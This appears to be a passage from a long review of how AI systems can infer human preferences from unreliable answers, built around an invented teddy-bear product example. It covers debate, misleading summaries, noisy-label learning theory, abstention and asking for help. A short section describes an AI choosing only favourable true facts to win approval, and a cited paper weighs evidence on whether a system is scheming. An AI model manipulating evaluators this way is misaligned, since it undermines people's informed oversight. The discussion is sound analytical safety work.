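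All these experiments needed an answer key, and there is none for a question such as whether the company should make the bears. Debate could still help with the factual parts of the question. If one AI system argued that the bears could feel pain and another that they couldn't, a shareholder would be in much the same position as the people who judged claims about COVID-19.

The case for debate assumes that one side has to defend something false and that the other can expose it. This assumption doesn't hold for the rest of the question. A debater who argues that companionship matters more than a small risk of suffering has not said anything false, so the opponent can only offer other considerations. The shareholder may form a preference that depends on which debater was more eloquent. Researchers could detect this influence by rewriting one side's speeches, as Liu and colleagues did, but they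 could not look up which verdict was correct or check whether the confident verdicts were better.

Breaking a question into parts has a similar limitation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers how people might use many smaller judgments to decide whether an AI system is safe. Experts could also disagree about one of these smaller judgments, such as how much a particular experiment reveals about whether the system is scheming. The paper argues that breaking up a question helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and that nobody yet knows how often this is true in AI safety research.

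A question can be hard to answer correctly even when each part of it is easy. If a verdict depends on ten separate judgments and a person gets each one right 95% of the time, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent.

### When the summary decides the verdict

People who can't read a whole plan have to rely on someone's summary of it. Suppose the AI's plan for the bears has 20 consequences that matter equally to a shareholder. She would welcome eight and regret twelve, so she would reject the plan if she knew about them all. The summary has room for five. If the writer chooses five at random, there is a 30% chance that she would welcome most of them. A writer who wants her approval can choose five she would welcome without writing anything false.

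Even an honest writer has to know what the shareholder cares about to choose the five consequences that matter most to her. An AI system that is asking her about the plan to find that out cannot yet know what to put in the summary. Wentworth's AI left the genocide out of its pictures because it had not yet learned that he would care about it, not because it intended to hide anything.

Recchia and colleagues warn that evaluators who know or can guess an AI system's recommendation may lean towards it, whatever method they use to check it. A shareholder who knows that the AI came up with the bears and that its earlier plans made money may read the summary looking for reasons to agree. The designer should at least leave the AI's recommendation out of the summary, and could mix the plan with others that the AI considered and rejected.

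### Testing evaluators on matched cases

Before relying on people's verdicts about a plan they cannot fully check, a designer can test the same people on similar plans whose quality is already known. The test plans should be about as long and technical as the real one, and the evaluators should have the same time and help. Old business plans are one source, because their results are known. For technical reasoning, *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides answers in which experts have marked the errors. Designers can also ask someone to hide a serious flaw in a sound plan.

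Overall accuracy is a poor measure of success in such a test. People who always agree with an AI that is right 75% of the time will score 75% without catching a single mistake. The designer should look separately at the cases the AI gets wrong.

The designer also needs to know how common flawed plans are. Suppose evaluators approve 90% of sound plans and 48% of flawed ones. The 48% is about the share of wrong programs that the students accepted in the worse condition of Wen and colleagues' experiment. An approved plan then has an 88% chance of being sound if 80% of all plans are sound, but a 65% chance if only half are.

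For a question of value, the designer can create a correct answer by telling evaluators which values to apply. For example, evaluators might be told to choose the cheapest plan that has at most a 1% chance of killing someone. The correct choice then depends only on facts that the designer knows. If people fail this test, they have not understood the plans well enough to apply their own values either. If they pass, the help they received gave them the facts they needed to apply that rule, but such help may still influence them when they have to decide for themselves what matters.

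### Comparing two descriptions

To find out whether the verdict depends on the summary, the designer can have two people or AI systems describe the plan independently, and give each description to a different random group. This tests more than the earlier wording tests, because the two descriptions may mention different facts.

Suppose 64% of the 150 shareholders who read the first description approve of the plan, and 38% of the 150 who read the second. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 11 points, so approval depends on the description. The designer should then add any fact that appears in only one description to the other, and show the revised versions to new groups. If approval is now 45% and 41%, the missing facts probably caused most of the gap. If the gap stays the same, the cause is more likely to be the tone, order or emphasis.

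Even when the verdicts are similar, both writers may have left the same thing out of their descriptions. This is especially likely if both writers are copies of one AI system, as the debaters were in Carro and colleagues' study. The designer could ask a third writer to look only for serious consequences that neither description mentions.

### Asking about one consequence at a time

The designer can add probabilities to conditional questions, like the earlier ones about whether the bears could feel pain, instead of asking people to judge the whole plan. One question might be whether shareholders would still want the bears if there were a 1% chance that the bears would suffer, and the next might use a 10% chance. Other people can then work out how likely suffering is.

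Suppose a shareholder would accept a 1% chance but not a 10% chance. If neuroscientists' estimates range from 20% to 60%, she would reject the plan whichever estimate is right. If they range from 0.1% to 60%, her verdict depends on which estimate is right, so the designer knows that she is missing a fact about the bears, not unsure of her values. More research on the tissue might settle the matter, but asking her to think harder would not help.

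Consequences can interact, so the designer also needs to ask about some combinations. A shareholder might accept a government ban on further bears, or the closure of the company if she could start another in the same business, but not both. With 20 consequences there are 190 pairs, too many to ask about, so somebody has to choose the important ones. The method also misses any consequence that nobody thought to list, such as the genocide, which Wentworth would have condemned immediately if anyone had asked him about it.

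## Acting on answers of doubtful reliability

Tests can show a designer roughly how reliable people's answers are, but the program still needs a way to use those answers. The weight it should give an answer depends on how often such answers are right. When there are several answers, it also depends on whether they tend to be wrong together.

### How much an answer should change a belief

Suppose a program considers two interpretations, A and B, equally likely, and asks a question on which they differ. Let $r$ be the probability that the reply favors the right interpretation. By Bayes' theorem, a reply that favors A multiplies the odds on A by

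$$\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

Suppose a program gives A a probability of 50%, and a person then favors A. If such replies are right 95% of the time, the probability should rise to 95%. If they are right 70% of the time, the probability should rise only to 70%. If three people who are each right 70% of the time all favor A, and their mistakes are independent, the probability should be about 93%. But if all three rely on the same analogy, the second and third replies add no information, and the probability should stay at 70%.

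A designer often doesn't know whether people share a source of error. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they do, and each person is right 70% of the time. If three people agree, the designer can be 76% confident in their answer, but if ten agree, only 71%. Ten independent people would rarely all agree, so agreement among all ten suggests that they share a source of error.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the same problem in AI safety research. A company might combine hundreds of experiments into one estimate of how safe its next model is. Even if each result is correct, the estimate could be far too confident because the experiments rest on the same assumptions. According to the paper, this is likely to get worse when AI agents do the research, since they share training data and may produce too many results for anyone to trace the connections between them.

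Overestimating reliability leads to similar errors. The table shows what happens when a program treats replies as 95% reliable when only 60% are right.

| Replies that all favor A | Program's belief in A | Correct belief if mistakes are independent | Correct belief if everyone shares one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 69% | 60% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 77% | 60% |

If a program overestimates how reliable an answer is, the answer can outweigh good evidence. Suppose the program assigns A a 90% probability, with B as the only alternative, and then receives one reply in favor of B. If the reply is 60% reliable, the probability of A should fall to 86%. If the program assumes the reply is 95% reliable, it will lower that probability to 32%.

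Underestimating reliability mostly wastes time. If a program assumes answers are 60% reliable when they are actually 95% reliable, it needs eight more replies for one option than for the other to reach 95% confidence, which takes about nine questions instead of one.

Research on robots that learn from people shows a similar asymmetry. According to *I Know What You Meant* (2020), a robot that overestimates what a person is able to demonstrate can learn the wrong goal, because it mistakes the person's limitations for preferences. A robot that underestimates the person may learn nothing. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper picks a product in flashy packaging because they cannot judge the cheaper one on its merits, and a robot that doesn't realize this concludes that they like the packaging. In the most extreme case, such a mistake strongly shifts the robot's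 belief towards the opposite of what the person wants.

No model of human answers will be perfect, but some tolerate errors better than others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes theoretical work by Skalse and Abate, which found that any departure from perfect choice can mislead a program that assumes people always choose the best option. The logistic model, in which people make more mistakes when options are close in value, remains usable under a range of departures. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that under certain assumptions every improvement in the model of the person makes the learned goal more accurate.

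### How many questions to ask

The right number of questions depends on the kind of mistakes people make. In the simplest model, every reply is independent and has the same chance of being wrong, so the designer can repeat a question and take the majority answer. If people are right 70% of the time, the majority of 15 replies is right 95% of the time. If they are right 60% of the time, reaching 95% takes about 65 replies.

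Zhang and Li (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Massart and Tsybakov Noise*, consider a program that learns a flat boundary between two classes when the error rate never exceeds some figure η below one half. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the number of questions it needs is proportional to

$$\frac{d}{(1-2\eta)^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. Raising the error rate from 5% to 40% therefore makes learning about 20 times as expensive.

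In a second model, errors become more common near the decision boundary. Suppose people are right 60% of the time at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary and 51% of the time at 0.01. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the designer needs about 65 replies at the first distance and about 6,800 at the second. The designer should therefore decide beforehand how precisely the program must locate the boundary.

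Letting people say "I don't know" can greatly reduce the number of questions this search needs. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) describes a program that repeatedly asks about the points a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way along the range that contains the boundary. If people abstain significantly more often at the midpoint than at the first quarter, the boundary must be closer to the midpoint, so the program discards the first quarter of the range. It does the same at the other end, and it also uses the answers people give when they don't abstain. In one case the paper analyses, an earlier method needs 1,000 times as many questions to become ten times as precise, while this program needs ten times as many.

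This works only if abstentions become steadily more common towards the boundary. If 68% of people abstain at every point in the range, abstentions don't help locate the boundary. That could easily happen with Armstrong's teddy bears, because shareholders may find the bears so strange that they answer "I don't know" both when the risk of suffering is 1% and when it is 90%.

Errors are hardest to correct in the third model, where they are *persistent*, which Angluin and colleagues define as the same question always getting the same wrong answer. Repeating the question is then useless, so the designer should ask it once and spend the remaining effort on related questions. Suppose a shareholder would accept the bears at a 1% or 5% risk of suffering, reject them at 10% and 15%, but accept them at 20%. If a higher risk can only make the bears less acceptable, the last answer is probably a mistake,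 and the designer can use the other answers to correct it. This fails if the same misunderstanding affects all five answers.

| Kind of error | What repetition does | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and independent | Removes it gradually | Repeat until the majority is reliable enough |
| More common near the boundary | Removes it, at a rapidly growing cost | Set the precision needed, then stop |
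| Persistent | Nothing | Ask once, then ask related questions |

Answers about unfamiliar cases probably contain all three kinds of error. When people were retested on moral dilemmas and kidney choices, their answers varied a lot in ways that repetition could average out, but the experiments on wording and invented organisations found errors that many people shared. A designer who has to choose one error model for an unfamiliar case should assume that errors persist, because wrongly assuming they are independent leads to unjustified confidence.

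### Learning from people who may not know

Lang and Baum's failure with blurred digits led Angluin and colleagues to ask what a program can still learn when some questions have no reliable answer. They studied *membership queries*, which ask whether an example belongs to a category, and allowed some of the answers to be faulty. A faulty answer to a *limited* query is "I don't know", while a faulty answer to a *malicious* query is wrong, with nothing to mark it as wrong. In both models an imaginary opponent chooses which examples get faulty answers, and repeating a question gets the same answer.

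Angluin and colleagues proved that a program can learn certain rules despite either kind of faulty answer. In these rules, each feature can only count in a plan's favor, as in "approve a plan if it is cheap and safe, or if it is popular and reversible". The time the program needs grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem and the total size of the examples that get faulty answers.

The guarantee holds only if the program can do more than ask about single examples. It must also be able to submit a complete rule to someone who either confirms it or supplies a genuine counterexample. With malicious queries, this checker must be right about every example, including those on which the ordinary answers were wrong. No one can check a rule about what shareholders want that reliably.

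"I don't know" is easier to deal with than a wrong answer. If a program can learn a category efficiently despite wrong answers, it can also do so despite abstentions. Angluin and colleagues left open whether the reverse is true, but they found a category that takes far more questions to learn with wrong answers than with abstentions. This is a good reason to let people abstain instead of making them guess.

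In *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997) assume that wrong answers occur only near a category's boundary. Their program can learn a category bounded by two flat surfaces even if answers close to those surfaces are wrong. They point out that a "fuzzy" boundary need not matter if the program rarely meets examples near it. Urner, Ben David and Shamir (2012), in *Learning from Weak Teachers*, similarly assume that cheap labels are mostly right where neighboring cases have the same label and worse near boundaries. These assumptions are sensible for sorting photographs, but an AI that invents new products may keep producing cases on which people's answers are poor.

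Under Angluin and colleagues' rule, the finished program may classify "I don't know" cases either way. This is harmless for blurred digits, but it would let a program class the bears as acceptable because shareholders could not decide about them. In *Learning from a Consistently Ignorant Teacher*, Frazier, Goldman and colleagues (1994) avoid this by requiring the program to learn to sort cases into "yes", "no" and "don't know", as the teacher does.

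Frazier and colleagues also require the teacher to be consistent. The teacher must never say "I don't know" when their other answers already imply an answer. For example, a shareholder who rejects the bears at a 1% risk of suffering, and agrees that more risk is worse, cannot say "I don't know" about a 10% risk. Programs can still learn several kinds of rule from such a teacher, though the missing answers make one kind much harder to learn. Real people will sometimes be inconsistent, but a designer can check for this and ask them to reconsider.

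More recent work allows the finished program to abstain. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that abstains only on examples whose labels are close to a coin toss, so it can't skip questions that are merely difficult. Being able to abstain lets it learn from exponentially fewer labels than ordinary learning requires. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) shows that abstaining helps because programs that always ask about the examples they are least certain about can get trapped in noisy regions, where more answers do not make them more certain.

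In the theory, an abstention is penalized slightly less than a random guess. For the bears, the two mistakes may do very different amounts of harm, so the designer has to set the penalty for abstaining separately for each decision. If a misleading description makes nearly everyone answer "yes", the labels will not look like coin tosses, so the program will not abstain.

### Filtering out doubtful labels

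Programs that can request only a few labels often choose typical examples and let each label stand for similar examples nearby. One wrong label can then cause errors across the whole neighborhood. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) describes a program that looks for labels that seem wrong given the others. It treats the areas around them as still unexplored and requests labels for different examples there. This improved standard methods on several collections of images.

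Hard examples tend to be similar to one another, so mistakes form clusters. When the program identifies a likely cluster, it still selects questions from it, but fewer as its estimate of the overall error rate rises. This saves money on photographs, but in a survey about the bears it would direct questions away from the cases the designer needs to understand.

Their simplest filter also shows the limits of automatic cleaning. It trains several models on different parts of the labelled data and rejects a label if fewer than half of the models agree with it. It will catch a careless click on a picture of a cat but miss a mistake that everyone makes about every bear. It might also reject the answer of the one shareholder who had understood the case.

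### What to do when the answers fail

If people's answers to a strange question are too unreliable, the designer can first look for an easier question about the same difference, as the dividend question did for the two interpretations of what shareholders want. The designer can also ask for comparisons. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) studies programs that use them alongside ordinary labels. A shareholder may not know whether a 5% risk of suffering is acceptable but be sure that it is worse than a 1% risk. Once a program has ranked 100 plans from best to worst, about seven yes-or-no answers can locate the cutoff for acceptability. The last few will still be difficult because they concern plans close to the cutoff.

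The program can keep several interpretations instead of choosing one, and act only on plans that are acceptable under all of them. Frazier and colleagues' "don't know" category can work the same way, with a case counting as "yes" or "no" only if every rule in a set gives that answer. The policy becomes more restrictive as the set grows. If 90% of plans are acceptable under each of ten interpretations, independently, only about 35% are acceptable under all ten. The policy also gives no protection if every interpretation leaves out the same thing, such as the bears' capacity to suffer.

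A program can also postpone the decision or hand it to someone else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) starts with an agent that has two actions, one leading to permanent success and the other to permanent failure. The agent doesn't know which is which and can't learn by trying them, but it can ask a mentor. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor over time while asking for help more and more rarely, even if some mistakes are irreversible. The agent asks when a situation is unlike any it has seen, and it assumes that what it learned in one situation holds in similar ones.

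The guarantee can remain weak for a very long time. After $T$ steps, the limit on how far the agent falls behind its mentor is proportional to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions along which situations vary. Reducing the limit per step to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps with one dimension and $10^{22}$ times as many with ten. The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor, so asking a shareholder who is baffled by the bears would satisfy the theorem without leading to a good decision.

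An agent with no competent mentor may still have the option of not acting. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies agents that may decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. This is safe only if inaction does no harm, as when a company goes without teddy bears for a year, and not when a surgical robot would have to stop halfway through an operation.

### Whether a program can work out the strange cases itself

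The remaining option is to learn from cases that people judge well and extrapolate to the rest. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether a program could do this with guaranteed safety. An *ontology* is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. The post imagines a method that takes a predictive AI and people's answers to easy cases, and produces a reporter like the one in the diamond vault. The reporter must never say "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may wrongly say "no". It must also say "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

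Under these requirements, every "yes" is certain to be right, so the designer can add the new case to the easy set and run the method again. If a suitable predictor is always available for the next round, the process can always continue until it has answered every case.

Such a method would have to know how people would extend their concepts. The post gives the example of a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could have extended their categories in several reasonable ways, and they chose according to what they wanted the categories for. If extending a concept depends on values, and the easy cases contained only plain facts, it is hard to see how the method could have learned those values. The post conjectures, without proof, that no such method can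 exist.

One objection from readers was that repetition cannot create information, so anything the method learns in later rounds must already be present in the first set of answers. The writers agreed, but replied that nobody knows how much information those answers contain, and that the rounds might be steps in one long calculation. Another reader suggested that a realistic method would become less confident as it moved away from the original cases, and the writers approved. Otherwise small errors would add up. If each of 100 successive rounds is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

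One proposal for reducing such errors was to train separate systems on data from cameras, laser sensors and microphones, and accept a "yes" only if all of them agreed. A reader pointed out that any number of systems could each be 99% reliable and share the same 1% of mistakes. The three shareholders who rely on one analogy could likewise all make the same mistake.

The most damaging objection is that the post begins with questions that have objective answers, but its puzzle about values comes from cases where the concept itself is unsettled. In those cases, a reporter could answer "ambiguous", and the owner could choose a plan under which the diamond is clearly still in the vault.

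This reply requires the reporter to recognise an ambiguous case, which the writers think also takes knowledge of values. They imagine surgery that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to its molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because it can no longer digest any food on Earth. The same change would not harm a diamond. To know which changes matter, the reporter has to know what people want from dogs and from diamonds. It could refuse to judge anything unusual, but then it would also refuse many harmless plans.

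### Experiments on easy-to-hard generalisation

Studies conflict on whether training AI systems on easy problems makes them better at hard ones. A 2024 study by Peter Hase and colleagues found that training on easy questions worked almost as well as training on hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They used the scores of thousands of models to sort the questions in each of six standard tests into ten levels of difficulty, then trained models on one level and tested them on the others. The models improved mostly at neighboring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and some models did worse than they had without this training.

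Their measure of difficulty may explain part of the conflict. School grade, expert ratings and other human measures hardly matched how difficult questions were for the models, so earlier "hard" sets may have contained many that were easy for them. A designer therefore can't rely on people's sense of difficulty to judge how far a program is extrapolating. But the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may generalise better.

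The form of a problem also affects how well training carries over. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), most training methods that used only easy problems also improved results on harder problems of the same form. Results barely improved, or even got worse, when the same procedure appeared in a different form, though training in two stages helped. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports that a model trained on hard mathematics problems scored 40.0% on a much harder test, compared with 33.3% for one trained on easy problems. The test had 15 questions, so the difference is one question.

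*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) reports the most relevant experiments for strange cases. The researchers tested methods for getting true answers from a model when people can't label the hard questions. In one test, the model had to classify public statements as true or false, but the statements also differed in political leaning. Most methods sorted them by political leaning, which was more conspicuous to the model than truth. Another test mixed mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method would have produced confident answers about the mathematics and uncertain ones about the politics. No method was reliable across the tests, and combining several helped only partly.

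These failures resemble the ones expected with the bears, where a conspicuous feature such as cuteness may distract people from the one that matters, and where the question may have no settled answer. But the researchers could run these experiments only because they knew which answers were correct or which questions had none. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that nobody can check the results on the hard cases, so a designer who relies on generalisation has to predict how it will turn out. Extrapolation can suggest how people might judge a strange case, but on this evidence it should not be used to justify an irreversible action.

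### From a question to a decision

Suppose Armstrong's company has to choose one new product, and its AI has two equally likely interpretations of what shareholders want. Under interpretation A, they want whatever brings them the most income and enjoyment. Under interpretation B, they want this only if no creature suffers for it. All the figures in this example are invented.

The designer asks 100 shareholders whether the company should make the bears with human brain tissue, and 60 say yes. Interpretation A predicts that 70% would say yes, and B predicts 30%. A program that treated the replies as independent would put the odds at about 23 million to one in favor of A.

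But the order of the questions mattered, as it did in the earlier invented survey. Of the 50 shareholders who had first answered a question about donated tissue, only 21 said yes (42%), compared with 39 of the other 50 (78%). The designer therefore treats the whole survey as one doubtful answer. The company has records of 50 earlier surveys in which the order reversed the majority and later choices showed which interpretation was right. The overall majority had favored the right interpretation in 30 of them. Belief in A should therefore rise only from 50% to 60%.

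Next, the designer asks an easier question, whether the company should buy cheaper goose down from a farm where the birds may be in pain. Most shareholders say no, whatever the order or wording. The designer estimates that this answer is 90% reliable about geese, and that there is an 80% chance that people's attitude to geese carries over to the bears. If it doesn't carry over, the answer has a 50% chance of being right about the bears. The answer's overall reliability for the bears is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%, and the designer's belief in A falls from 60% to 25%.

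Neuroscientists put the chance that the bears can suffer at 70%. The designer values the bears at +10 under interpretation A. Under interpretation B, they are worth +10 if they can't suffer and −60 if they can, which gives an expected value of −39. The company could instead make ordinary bears without brain tissue, which are worth +6 under both interpretations.

| Belief in A (invented figures) | Expected value of bears with brain tissue | Value of ordinary bears |
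|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% (replies treated as independent) | +10 | +6 |
| 60% (survey treated as one doubtful answer) | −9.6 | +6 |
| 25% (after the question about geese) | −26.8 | +6 |

The program that treated the replies as independent would make the bears with brain tissue, but the designer should choose those bears only if belief in A exceeds 92%. The value of −60 for suffering is the hardest figure to justify, but the choice hardly depends on it. Even at 60% belief in A, ordinary bears are better if the loss from suffering is greater than about 4.

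The company could also wait for a laboratory test that would show for certain whether the tissue can suffer. There is a 30% chance that it can't, in which case the company would make the original bears, for a value of +10. Otherwise it would make ordinary bears, for +6. The expected value is 7.2, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay reduces that value by less than 1.2. If the delay reduces it by more, the company should make ordinary bears now. Another survey about the original bears could change this choice only by making A much more likely. Even an independent answer in favor of A that was right 95% of the time would raise belief in A only from 25% to 86%, short of the 92% needed.
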